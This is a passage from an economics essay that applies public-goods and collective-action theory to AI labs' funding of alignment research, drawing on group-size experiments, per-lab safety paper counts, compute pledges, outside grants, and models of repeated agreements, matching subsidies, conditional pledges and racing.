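Students have also acted as competing firms in experiments. Like Olson's wheat farmers, these firms would all gain if each limited its output. Nosenzo and colleagues review several of these experiments, and in most of them restraint was harder to sustain with more firms. In one by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, markets with two firms showed some collusion, while firms in larger markets tended to produce more than in the Nash equilibrium. In two older experiments, prices were higher when there were fewer firms, although theory predicted the same price for any number of firms.

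In these market experiments, a few rivals interacted repeatedly, as AI labs do. The results support the view that firms in a small industry can more easily hold back for the common good. However, the players were individuals deciding alone, without the boards, investors and internal disagreements of a real company.

### When each gift makes almost no difference

Olson was most pessimistic about groups in which no single contribution has a noticeable effect. A group of 100 in which each member receives 0.3 cents for every one-cent token contributed is a poor test of this, because the group receives 30 cents in total from each token.

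*The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, by Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, reports experiments with returns as low as 0.02. The researchers connected laboratories at four German universities so that groups of up to 100 could play together for cash. In total, 5,160 people took part, and each had 120 euro cents a round for ten rounds.

Groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 gave 22.8% of their money, compared with 26.9% for groups of eight with a return of 0.25. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only eight groups of each kind. In the other three combinations that Weimann and colleagues used to test Olson's claim, groups of 60 or 100 gave significantly less than the groups of eight. By the last round, the large groups gave between 3% and 8% and the small ones 13%. The paper's conclusion that large groups can provide a public good "in the same way as small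 groups" is therefore too strong. The results do refute the prediction that large groups with tiny returns give nothing, at least over ten rounds.

Some of the experiments also show what happens when more people divide the same gain. In each row of the next table, a cent given earns the same total for the smaller group as for the larger one.

| Study | Group's gain from one cent | Smaller group gives | Larger group gives |
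|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and colleagues | 3 cents | 43% (4 players) | 26% (10 players) |
| Weimann and colleagues | 2 cents | 27% (8 players) | 13% (100 players) |
| Weimann and colleagues | 1.2 cents | 12% (20 players) | 11% (60 players) |
| Weimann and colleagues | 2.4 cents | 19% (40 players) | 20% (60 players) |
| Weimann and colleagues | 3.6 cents | 26% (30 players) | 26% (60 players) |
| Isaac and colleagues | 30 cents | 39% (40 players) | 40% (100 players) |

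Dividing the gain among more people reduced giving sharply when the smaller group had four or eight members, but not when it had 20 or more. The cost of giving may partly explain this. The giver's loss on each cent rises from 0.25 to 0.7 cents when their return falls from 0.75 to 0.3 cents, but only from 0.94 to 0.98 cents when their return falls from 0.06 to 0.02 cents. Cost doesn't explain the last row, where the loss also rose from 0.25 to 0.7 cents but giving stayed the same.

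Weimann and colleagues suggest that people give when they can easily see that everyone would gain if all of them gave. They measure this by how far the return exceeds 1/*N*, the return at which the group gets back exactly what a member gives. The difference was 0.01 both for groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 and for groups of 100 with a return of 0.02, and these groups gave similar shares, 12.0% and 13.4%. In most of their regressions, this difference predicted giving better than the group's total gain did.

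The top row matters most for AI labs, because the industry is about that size. Isaac and Walker's earlier experiment had the same design and a similar result. The clearest experimental support for Olson's mechanism, in which newcomers reduce each member's share of the gain, therefore comes from small groups, although Olson was more worried about large ones.

### When Chinese Wikipedia lost contributors

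In the budget model, a contributor gives more when another leaves. *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) found the opposite among volunteers. After a block suddenly reduced the number of people using Chinese Wikipedia, contributors who still had access cut their contributions by 42.8% on average.

Zhang and Zhu attribute the fall to social effects. Contributors to an encyclopedia get some satisfaction from writing for and with others, and they get more when the group is larger. The block came from outside, so the group can't have shrunk because contributors lost interest. But the block kept out readers as well as writers, so it is hard to tell whether contributors wrote less because they had fewer colleagues or because they had a smaller audience.

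Alignment researchers may have a similar motive. Another lab adds people who read their papers and test and build on their methods, which could make publishing more rewarding. However, researchers don't usually set their company's alignment budget, and executives have reason to value this recognition mainly as a way to attract and keep staff. The Wikipedia result is therefore better evidence about how willingly researchers share their work than about how much alignment research a lab will fund.

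### Testing neutrality

The neutrality theorem applies to people who would give something even if purely self-interested. Testing it therefore requires a return that starts above 1 and falls as total contributions rise, whereas the experiments above used fixed returns.

The income redistribution experiment mentioned earlier supports the theorem's prediction about total giving, but it is weak evidence for the theorem's reasoning because players adjusted their giving by less than predicted. The total would also stay the same if every player gave 30% of their tokens. Moving 5 tokens from one player to another would then make the first give 1.5 fewer and the second 1.5 more, instead of the 5 fewer and 5 more that the theorem predicts.

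A levy distinguishes the two explanations better. If an experimenter takes 5 tokens for the public good from a player who always gives 30%, the player would cut voluntary giving by only 1.5 tokens instead of the full 5, and the total would rise. *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior* (Ribar and Wilhelm, 2002) reports that in experiments of this kind by Andreoni and by Gary Bolton and Elena Katok, voluntary giving fell substantially, but by less than the levy.

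In Ribar and Wilhelm's own data on American funding for 125 international relief organizations from 1986 to 1992, however, neither government grants to a charity nor spending by other charities that did similar work displaced much private giving to that charity.

They argue that both results can be right if donors care about the cause and also enjoy giving. When there are few donors, each one cares whether the cause gets another dollar, so public money replaces part of what they would have given. As the number of donors grows, the cause receives more from others, and each donor's dollar matters less to it. Eventually, enjoyment can be a donor's only reason to give the last dollar, and public money no longer displaces their giving. With other preferences, displacement instead becomes complete as the number of donors grows.

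A few AI labs are more like the players in a small experiment than like thousands of donors. If the labs respond as those players did, they would offset much of a levy, but not all of it. In an industry with very many developers, most of the alignment research that labs still published might be work they wanted to do for their own reasons, such as improving a product.

### From students to AI labs

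In most of these experiments, a self-interested player would give nothing, whereas labs have selfish reasons to fund some alignment research. In the first section's example, another dollar of research is worth a dollar to each lab at the equilibrium of $100 million, but only 75 cents at $125 million. A game with a return of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a decision about funding research beyond the equilibrium, and can't show how the equilibrium changes when another lab enters. The shares that students gave also can't be used to predict what labs will spend, because a student gives up less than a cent per token, while a lab might give up thousands of chips.

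The finding that larger groups give more when the return is low probably doesn't carry over to labs. It seems to depend on people valuing the benefit their gift brings to other members. For a lab, the other members are competitors, and it may prefer that they gain nothing. The people who run a lab may care a lot about the public, but adding a sixth developer gives them little more reason to contribute, because the public would have benefited from their research anyway.

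The effect of a lower private return is more likely to hold. Students in small groups gave much less when each received a smaller share of the gain, even though they were far from purely selfish. A company that answers to investors has more reason to respond this way. This supports the earlier conclusion that a new developer can reduce alignment funding by taking some of its rivals' business.

The evidence that pairs cooperate better than groups of eight is also relevant, but labs, unlike the students, don't know of any last round, which affects how long cooperation lasts. Isaac and colleagues tested the effect of a longer horizon on groups of ten with a return of 0.3. In two groups that played 40 rounds, giving fell from 57.5% to 6.8%. In one group that played 60 rounds, it fell from 51% to 19.2%. Giving declined more slowly when more rounds remained, so the rapid decline in ten-round games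 probably exaggerates how quickly labs would stop contributing. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) find that, in theory, when play is repeated, additional members strengthen the incentive to contribute in relatively small groups and weaken it in relatively large ones.

The effect of group size may also depend on what players know about each other. Nosenzo and colleagues showed players what each member had given after every round, while Isaac and colleagues showed them only the group's total. This may be one reason group size mattered at the high return in the first experiment but not in the second. Labs see only part of what their rivals do, so their situation falls between the two.

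The experiments by Isaac, Nosenzo, Weimann and their colleagues provide little evidence about dividing a fixed pool of resources among more players. Each new player brought a full set of tokens, as a new lab does when it brings its own money and staff. If pairs still gave 72% and groups of eight still gave 49% when both had the same total number of tokens, the larger groups would give about a third less. But each player in a group of eight would then have a quarter as many tokens as each player in a pair, and might well give a different share of them.

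## Does the labs' observed alignment spending fit the predictions?

Labs seldom disclose what they spend on alignment, and the figures they do publish rarely separate research that rivals can use from work on their own products. Any test of the predictions therefore has to rely on indirect measures, mainly published papers, a few figures for compute and staff, and gifts to outside researchers.

### Nine developers compared

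The most useful count of papers is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list of papers up to July 2025 for AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors labs, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The list covers work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. It excludes capability research and papers on hallucination. Its scope is fairly close to what counts as a contribution in the models, although preventing misuse isn't strictly alignment.

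| Developer | Size | Safety papers, 2023–2024 | Safety papers, January 2025 – May 2026 | Other contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over $50 billion annualized revenue, July 2026 (company forecast) | 18 | 28 | About 6% of research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026; funded fellowships |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion annualized revenue, July 2026 | 14 | 14 | $7.5 million to an outside research fund, February 2026 |
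| Google DeepMind | About $400 billion revenue, 2025 (parent company Alphabet) | 24 | 16 | $5–15 million a year in outside grants |
| Meta | About $200 billion revenue, 2025 | 5 | 4 | No grant program found |
| Alibaba | About $137 billion revenue, year to March 2025 | 1 | 3 | Open models |
| xAI | $250 billion valuation, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| DeepSeek | No public accounts | 0 | 0 | Open models and training checkpoints |
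| Z.ai | About $44 million revenue, 2024 | 0 | 0 | Open models |
| Mistral | About €12 billion valuation, September 2025 | 0 | 0 | Open models |

The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are rough estimates of annualized revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year. Anthropic told investors that its annualized revenue would pass $50 billion by the end of July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the two companies' combined figure at about $100 billion, which leaves about $50 billion for OpenAI. The valuation of xAI comes from its sale to SpaceX, and Mistral's comes from a funding round. The other companies reported their own revenue.

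Alphabet's revenue doesn't show how large DeepMind's budget is, because most of it comes from advertising and nobody outside the company knows how much of it DeepMind can spend. The number of chips a lab has would be a better measure of its size, since the budget model works best for research that needs a lot of compute, but chips are hard to count from outside. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces Anthropic's compute through its suppliers' accounts, where the two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear only as part of much larger totals.

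### Do the largest labs give the most?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published 58 of the 65 papers in the later period, or 89%. This concentration seems to fit Olson's expectation that a few large members would supply nearly everything, but the labs' ranking by size doesn't match their ranking by papers. Alphabet's revenue is about eight times Anthropic's, yet Anthropic published 28 papers and Google DeepMind published 16. Meta, with four times Anthropic's revenue, published four.

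In Olson and Zeckhauser's data, larger NATO members tended to spend a larger share of their income on defense. Among the five companies that published any safety papers in the later period, the rank correlation between 2025 revenue and the number of papers is −0.3. Five companies are far too few to distinguish this from zero, but the result doesn't support the idea that the richest company pays for alignment research.

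Revenue from AI is a better guide to a lab's stake than its parent's total revenue, and Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their money from AI. Cape Fear Advisors, drawing on press reports, put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026. Anthropic was clearly the smaller company in 2025, but it published 20 safety papers that year, compared with nine from OpenAI.

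The model can explain this if Anthropic cares more about alignment or does the research more cheaply, but it has more trouble explaining why both labs contribute. Suppose we use revenue to measure resources, giving OpenAI 13 units and Anthropic 4, and OpenAI wants 2% of its full income to go to alignment. OpenAI would fund 0.26 units alone. Anthropic would add to this only if it wanted more than 6.1% of its own full income to go to alignment, but above 6.6% it would fund so much by itself that OpenAI would stop.

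Both labs therefore contribute only if Anthropic's preferred share is between 6.1% and 6.6%. Once the two have equal revenue, as they roughly did by July 2026, the range is 1.96% to 2.04%. No single preferred share falls in both ranges, yet both labs were still publishing alignment research in 2026. The budget model could avoid this conflict if labs wanted to spend a much larger share of their resources on alignment, but Anthropic's compute figure makes that doubtful. More likely, each lab has its own reasons to do alignment research, such as better products or easier hiring, and would continue whatever its rivals published.

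The strict threshold model, in which a lab somewhat smaller than the leader spends nothing on alignment research, fits the leading labs poorly. The number of papers fits well with a looser version in which the leaders fund most of this research.

### Do small labs and newcomers give nothing?

Four of the nine companies have no papers on the list. Z.ai and Mistral are small by any measure, so the model predicts that they would have none. DeepSeek is probably small too, though it doesn't publish accounts.

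The zero for xAI is harder to attribute to size. SpaceX valued the company at $250 billion, about a quarter of investors' $965 billion valuation of Anthropic a few months later. A lab a quarter of the leader's size is predicted to give nothing if it has the same preferences. But Anthropic was about a third of OpenAI's size in mid-2025 and published more than OpenAI. A company with a quarter of the leader's resources can afford to produce a few papers a year if it wants to.

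Three of the four non-publishers, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, started in 2023. They offer the most direct evidence available of what another developer adds, and by this count they have added nothing. That agrees with the prediction that a newcomer too small to contribute leaves the total unchanged if it brings its own resources. It doesn't show whether they lowered the total by hiring people from labs that publish. The nine companies' combined output rose from 22 papers in 2023 to 40 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, so there was no visible collapse, but it might have risen further without the three newcomers. Anthropic, which was a newcomer in 2021, does publish, so new labs don't always add nothing.

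Counting papers may understate the contribution of companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Much interpretability work by outside researchers requires access to a model's internals, which anyone can get by downloading a model from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. DeepSeek also releases checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, which let researchers study how behavior develops. The Future of Life Institute treats such releases as support for outside safety research.

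These releases help others do alignment research, but they aren't alignment research. They also help rivals build better products, and the institute notes that the models have no safeguards that resist tampering. A company may release weights to win users, with the benefit to alignment only a by-product, but the Chinese labs and Mistral still deserve some credit for contributing to the field.

### Does concern for safety predict giving better than size?

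The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is the clearest evidence that a lab's concern about safety matters. Anthropic, which is safety-focused, published more alignment research than OpenAI both while it was smaller and after it caught up in size. Mistral has published nothing on the list, and the Future of Life Institute finds that its leadership consistently plays down the risks of frontier AI.

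xAI is a counterexample. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, and the company registered as a benefit corporation in 2023 with the stated purpose of having a positive effect on society. It dropped that legal status in May 2024. The institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. It also concluded that public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were a poor guide to what their companies do.

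Even Anthropic's statements depend on the audience. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats slowing down as a task for the whole industry, not Anthropic alone.

A company's statements about safety predict its publications imperfectly, though probably better than its revenue does. A long-standing research team may matter as much. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had alignment researchers before chatbots became a large business, while xAI had to build a team from scratch during a race. An established team makes research cheaper, which in the model can affect funding as much as concern does. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of concern from that of experience, because the labs with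 the most concern tend to have the most experience.

### Compute promised and compute used

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. It was the most specific pledge a leading lab had made. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. That month the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of its total as it grew, because the pledge covered only what it had secured by July 2023.

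Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since given a figure for actual use, and proposed that labs report how they allocate compute. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

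The 6% figure is one company's own estimate for a single week. It is a share of research compute, and would be lower as a share of all compute, which includes the chips that serve customers. It is close to the 5% that Gan assumed for safety research, but Gan's figure was a share of all of a lab's resources.

We also can't infer from the 6% figure how much Anthropic cares about alignment. Suppose that research compute were its whole budget and that rivals could use all of its safety work. A lab spending 6% would want 6% of its resources to go to alignment if it were the only contributor, 11% if it were one of two equal contributors, and 24% if it were one of five. The 6% could therefore come from a lab that isn't free riding at all or from one that would spend four times as much if the other labs gave nothing.

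### Gifts to outside researchers

A lab's gifts to outside research are probably the closest match to the contributions in the models, because the results are usually open to everyone and the donor gets less of a head start than it would from its own experiments. These gifts are especially small, as we would expect if labs free ride.

In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute and financed jointly with other donors. The gift was about 0.06% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Google DeepMind gives $5–15 million a year, according to the Future of Life Institute, which cites a third-party website. Even the upper figure is less than 0.004% of Alphabet's revenue. Anthropic pays outside fellows to work on safety questions with its researchers for four months. Anthropic and OpenAI also give researchers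 credit for using their models, usually $1,000 at Anthropic and up to $1,000 at OpenAI.

The small size of these gifts is the best evidence among the figures here that labs underfund work whose benefits they can't keep, but it doesn't prove free riding. A lab might think that its own staff, with access to unreleased models, can do more with the money. Fellowships also help with recruitment, so they aren't pure gifts. Lack of cash doesn't explain Anthropic's small gifts, since by Mowshowitz's account it had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

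The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation may become a much larger source of funding. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion after the company's restructuring in October 2025. It has committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, and promised to invest at least $1 billion of this in the year from March 2026. The resilience program includes independent testing and foundational safety research. If a tenth of that first $1 billion went to research that all labs could use, that $100 million would be about 13 times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project. It would also be an income effect like the one in the budget model, because the foundation can give more when its OpenAI shares are worth more.

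### Do labs respond to growth and to each other?

Year-to-year comparisons are a closer test of the models' predictions about change. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's count rose from 11 papers to 20, while OpenAI's fell from 12 to nine, Google DeepMind's from 11 to nine and Meta's from five to one. The other three labs' combined output fell by nine papers, the same number Anthropic added, as would be expected under complete displacement.

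This is weak evidence of displacement, because only one of the three year-to-year comparisons looks like displacement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all published more in 2024 than in 2023. In the first five months of 2026, Anthropic published eight papers, about the same rate as in 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all sped up.

Researchers moving between labs is also a simpler explanation for part of the change. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of work. A move like this can leave the total amount of alignment research unchanged even if no lab reacts to another's output. Without such moves, the end of OpenAI's superalignment team might have been a good test of whether labs make up for a rival's cuts.

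The labs' growth is harder to reconcile with the budget model. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about twelvefold between July 2025 and July 2026, but it published at almost the same rate in early 2026 as in 2025. All nine companies together published almost the same number of papers in 2025 as in 2024. If papers tracked spending, this would suggest that richer labs don't buy more alignment research, as in Olson's model, where only a lab's stake matters. But a lab's stake has presumably grown with its revenue, so flat output doesn't fit Olson's model well either.

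More likely, the number of papers doesn't track spending. A study on a frontier model can cost far more than one on a small model did in 2023, and research started with new money takes time to be published. The flat count is a reason not to assume that growth will lead to enough alignment funding, but it doesn't show that funding has stayed flat.

### What the figures leave out

The count gives a week's work the same weight as a year's. It also depends on judgments about which work is relevant to extreme risks, and the people making those judgments changed in mid-2025. Companies define safety research differently. When the Future of Life Institute asked about technical safety teams, Z.ai described a safety center that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. The center has more than ten technical staff and no papers on the list.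 Z.ai does safety research under a broad definition, but little of it may be useful to its rivals.

The survey asked each company for a number of staff, but only Z.ai gave one. OpenAI listed eight areas of work under two leaders, and Anthropic and Meta named their teams. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Without numbers, we can't compare how much of their scarce talent the labs put into alignment.

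Labs also publish safety research outside formal papers. In December 2025, OpenAI started a blog for safety research in progress, with posts on topics such as training agents to report their own misbehavior. A lab that moved from formal papers to shorter posts could appear to contribute less even if its rivals learned just as much and learned it sooner.

The count leaves out unpublished work. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford HAI, notes that frontier labs are disclosing less. Secret research isn't a contribution, but leaving it out makes it impossible to tell whether a lab has cut its alignment research or just stopped sharing it. The two cases call for different remedies, since a lab that has stopped sharing could raise its contribution at almost no cost by publishing.

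The largest gap in the evidence is that no one has observed what a lab would give if the others gave nothing, so free riding can't be measured directly. Labs' published policies offer a hint, but they concern each lab's own conduct rather than its funding of alignment research. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that the level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

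Under these policies, a lab does less when its rivals do less, whereas in the budget model it gives more when they give less. Both could be true, because the policies concern precautions that slow a lab down, where matching the least careful rival makes sense, while the model concerns research that everyone can use. The policies therefore don't show that labs would cut their shared research if a rival did.

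### What would count against the predictions

Each prediction could turn out to be wrong in a recognizable way, if labs reported their spending by a common definition:

- **The largest lab pays more than its share.** Smaller labs would put as large a fraction of their compute into shared alignment research as the leader does, for work that brings them no commercial benefit.
- **Labs well below the leader give nothing.** A lab with a fraction of the leader's resources, and no unusual concern for alignment, would keep funding costly research that its products don't need. The steady output of three labs of changing relative size already counts against the strict version.
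- **Labs cut back when others give more.** A lab would greatly expand its published research, or end it without its researchers joining a rival, and the other labs would carry on as before.
- **Another developer adds little.** A well-funded newcomer would publish a large amount of alignment research and the existing labs would not reduce theirs.
- **Dividing a fixed pool lowers the total.** A lab would split in two without new money, and the halves would together contribute as much as the original.
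- **Transfers between contributors are neutral.** Chips would move from one publishing lab to another, and the total would change for good even though both went on contributing.

Two current deals could help test the budget model. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns xAI, for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029. If xAI would otherwise have used those chips, the deal moves a scarce resource from a lab that publishes no safety research to the one that publishes the most. The model predicts that total alignment research will rise as a result, although Anthropic pays for the chips with money it could have spent on other things. Google also supplies chips to Anthropic, but both labs publish safety research, so the model predicts little change from that deal.

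Paper counts are too crude to detect either effect, but compute figures might. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its figures from inside the company, and it expects its allocation to change if labs agree to slow down together. However well checked, one lab's figures would not show how other labs respond. At least two or three of the leading labs would need to report the same measure over several years, including how much of the research they had published.

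## Can a small number of labs agree to fund more?

In the contribution model, each lab decides once and takes the others' contributions as given. Real labs set a new budget every year, see some of how their rivals spent the previous year's, and can sign contracts. Each of these differences could raise funding above the model's equilibrium level, and the number of labs affects how well each works.

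### When labs decide again every year

In the first section's example, another dollar of research is worth 2 − *G*/100 dollars to each lab, where *G* is total funding in millions of dollars a year. Five labs acting separately fund $100 million a year, an average of $20 million each. They would gain most as a group by funding $180 million, or $36 million each. The average lab's net gain, the value of the research to it minus what it pays, would then rise from $130 million to $162 million. But if four labs paid $36 million each, the fifth could pay nothing and gain $184 million.

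Suppose the labs agree to fund the efficient total and to go back to acting separately once they discover that one of them has cheated. Let *K* be a lab's yearly gain from keeping the agreement, *D* its gain while it cheats unnoticed, and *S* its gain when all the labs act separately. If the others take *L* years to notice, a lab keeps the agreement when

*K* ≥ (1 − δ^*L*) × *D* + δ^*L* × *S*

Here δ is the weight a lab gives to next year compared with this year. It is low for a lab that expects the race to end soon. The table assumes each lab believes there is a 50% chance each year that the race will end and eliminate all later gains, so δ is 0.5.

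| Labs | Keeping the agreement | Cheating unnoticed | Acting separately | Longest delay the agreement survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112.5 | 125 | 100 | 12 months |
| 5 | 162 | 184.3 | 130 | 15 months |
| 10 | 180.5 | 195.8 | 140 | 22 months |

More labs make the agreement easier to keep in this example. A lab that cheats can save at most its own share of the bill, which falls from 75 with two labs to 19 with ten, and each lab has more to lose if the agreement collapses. The effect is weaker in the square-root example where newcomers take part of the others' gain, with longest delays of 8, 10 and 11 months.

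Paul Pecorino similarly found in 1999 that cooperation can last even in an infinitely large group if members can see what everyone did, according to *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014). Val Lambson had found in the 1980s that collusion between firms in a market generally breaks down as their number grows, so the effect of group size depends on what the members are cooperating to provide.

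Whether an agreement to fund more holds also depends on how quickly labs notice cheating, which is probably harder to spot when there are more labs. In the example, total research falls by a third when one of two labs cheats, but by a tenth when one of ten does.

### Why a middling number can be best

Wang and Zudenkova study groups whose members can't tell who cheated. In each period, each member can contribute with probability *q*, and only that member knows whether it could. One contribution is enough for everybody. If nobody contributes, all the members stop cooperating for a time, even if nobody cheated. A member that could have contributed but didn't therefore goes unpunished whenever another member contributes.

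This describes warnings about dangerous failures better than it describes research budgets. Suppose that each lab has a 20% chance of discovering a failure in a given period. Warning the others costs it 1 unit, perhaps in reputation, and brings it nothing, since it already knows. The warning is worth 10 units to each lab that didn't know. If cooperation ends for good the first time no warning comes, Wang and Zudenkova's condition for a lab to keep sharing becomes

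α × [8 × (1 − α) − 1] ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

where α = 0.8^(*N* − 1) is the chance that none of the other labs discovered the failure, and δ is now the weight on the next period. The lowest δ that sustains sharing is 0.68 with two labs, 0.40 with five, 0.56 with ten and 0.91 with twenty.

A lab with only one partner gains little from the arrangement, because the partner rarely knows anything it doesn't, while a lab with nineteen partners can keep quiet and be almost certain that one of them will give the warning. The arrangement is easiest to sustain with five labs in this example, but if each lab had a 50% chance of discovering the failure, it would be easier with two than with any larger number. If a lab loses little enough by warning the others, adding members can make the arrangement harder to sustain at every group size.

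Labs could also take turns, so that only one of the labs that know about a failure has to report it. Wang and Zudenkova find that this makes cooperation easier, because members no longer make duplicate contributions. Under further assumptions, a medium-sized group can also be best when contributions add up, which is closer to how research funding works. A lab that cut its alignment budget could blame a chip shortage or a failed experiment, and its rivals would have trouble checking.

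### Bargaining over the bill

Before labs can keep an agreement, they have to settle how much each will contribute, and unequal labs may disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example, two labs have 60 and 40 units of resources. Without an agreement, the larger lab funds 12 units and the smaller one funds nothing, while the efficient total is 20. If they split that total in proportion to their resources, the smaller lab would contribute 8 and be worse off than with no agreement. It gains only if it contributes less than 4.8, and the larger lab gains only if it contributes less than 17.8.

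The smaller lab's share therefore has to fall between 2.2 and 4.8 units. Both labs would gain from any split in this range, but each has a reason to hold out for its preferred end and to understate how much it values the research. Five labs form ten pairs that might disagree in this way, and ten labs form 45. A smaller group should reach a deal sooner, even if a larger group would find the deal easier to keep.

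### Matching

Labs can also change each other's incentives by sharing costs. Suppose that labs A and B each promise to pay half the cost of any shared research the other does. A dollar of research then costs the lab that does it 50 cents, so both want more research until the benefit to each of another dollar, 2 − *G*/100, falls to 0.5. Total funding is then $150 million, the efficient level, instead of $100 million. However they divide the work, each pays $75 million, and its net gain rises from $100 million to $112.5 million.

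Faias and colleagues trace the idea to Varian, who showed in a 1994 paper that two contributors can both gain by subsidizing each other's contributions. With the best choice of subsidies, they reach a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each pays its own share of the cost and both want the same total funding given those shares.

In this example, self-interest is enough to make either lab offer the first subsidy. Suppose A offers to pay 1% of B's costs. B now wants $101 million of research, while A still wants only $100 million, so B does all of it and A's bill drops from $50 million to about $1 million. B can reverse this by offering to pay 2% of A's costs, and A can then offer 3%. The bidding stops when both offer half, because each lab then pays the same whether it does the research or subsidizes it.

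Matching works in the budget model too. Two labs with 50 units each would raise their total funding from 11.1 to 20 units. With five equal labs, each would have to pay for a fifth of everyone's research, so each would need to check the spending of four others. According to Faias and colleagues, Liu showed in 2019 that small matching grants always benefit everyone if everyone already contributes, but may not if some don't. A start-up that would otherwise have given nothing might reasonably refuse to join.

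If a rival subsidizes half the cost of a lab's alignment research, the lab also has a reason to label product work as alignment. Much real alignment research improves products too, so labs may dislike paying a competitor's engineers to do it. A joint fund for outside researchers avoids both problems, but those researchers lack the labs' experience and access to unreleased models.

### Pledges that depend on others

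A lab can promise to contribute on the condition that enough others do. The next table covers the same five labs as before, which would each gain 130 without an agreement. The labs that sign an agreement fund the total that is best for them as a group and split the cost equally. The others then give nothing.

| Labs that sign | Total research | Net gain of each signer | Net gain of each non-signer |
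|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 130 |
| 2 | 150 | 112.5 | 187.5 |
| 3 | 167 | 138.9 | 194.4 |
| 4 | 175 | 153.1 | 196.9 |
| 5 | 180 | 162 | – |

Without a condition, the agreement falls apart because labs gain by leaving. A lab that leaves a group of five raises its gain from 162 to 197, and the next one to leave does almost as well. If only two labs remained, they would do worse than if they had never signed.

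Requiring a minimum number of signers prevents this. If the pledge takes effect only when all five labs sign, a lab that refuses gets 130 instead of 162, so it signs. If three are enough, three sign and the other two free ride. A higher minimum gives a higher total, but it also makes the deal easier to block. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is 81% with two labs, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

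The condition also has to be believable. If four labs have signed and the fifth refuses, the four would gain 153 each by going ahead without it and only 130 by giving up, and the fifth lab may count on that. The repeated agreement has the same weakness, since four labs have little reason to abandon their research to punish one cheater. A contract could force them to follow through. Resentment could also lead them to do so, if they would rather lose money than let a rival profit from them.

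A usable pledge also needs a trigger that others can check. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter sets no measurable criteria for such a project and describes the typical trigger only as a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

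### Agreeing on speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the September 2026 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, gives the most detailed account of when AI firms might hold back without government intervention. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, up to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold advances at a slower speed, *g*. While either firm is ahead of this threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

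Firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety. The outcome depends on λ, the effective rate of disaster if they race:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Both firms' profits grow enough from racing to outweigh the danger.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria. Each firm's best choice depends on what its rival does.
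- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. A firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, for example, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that slows against a rival that always races earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it races too. The firms can sustain restraint here by threatening to race forever once either departs from the agreement.

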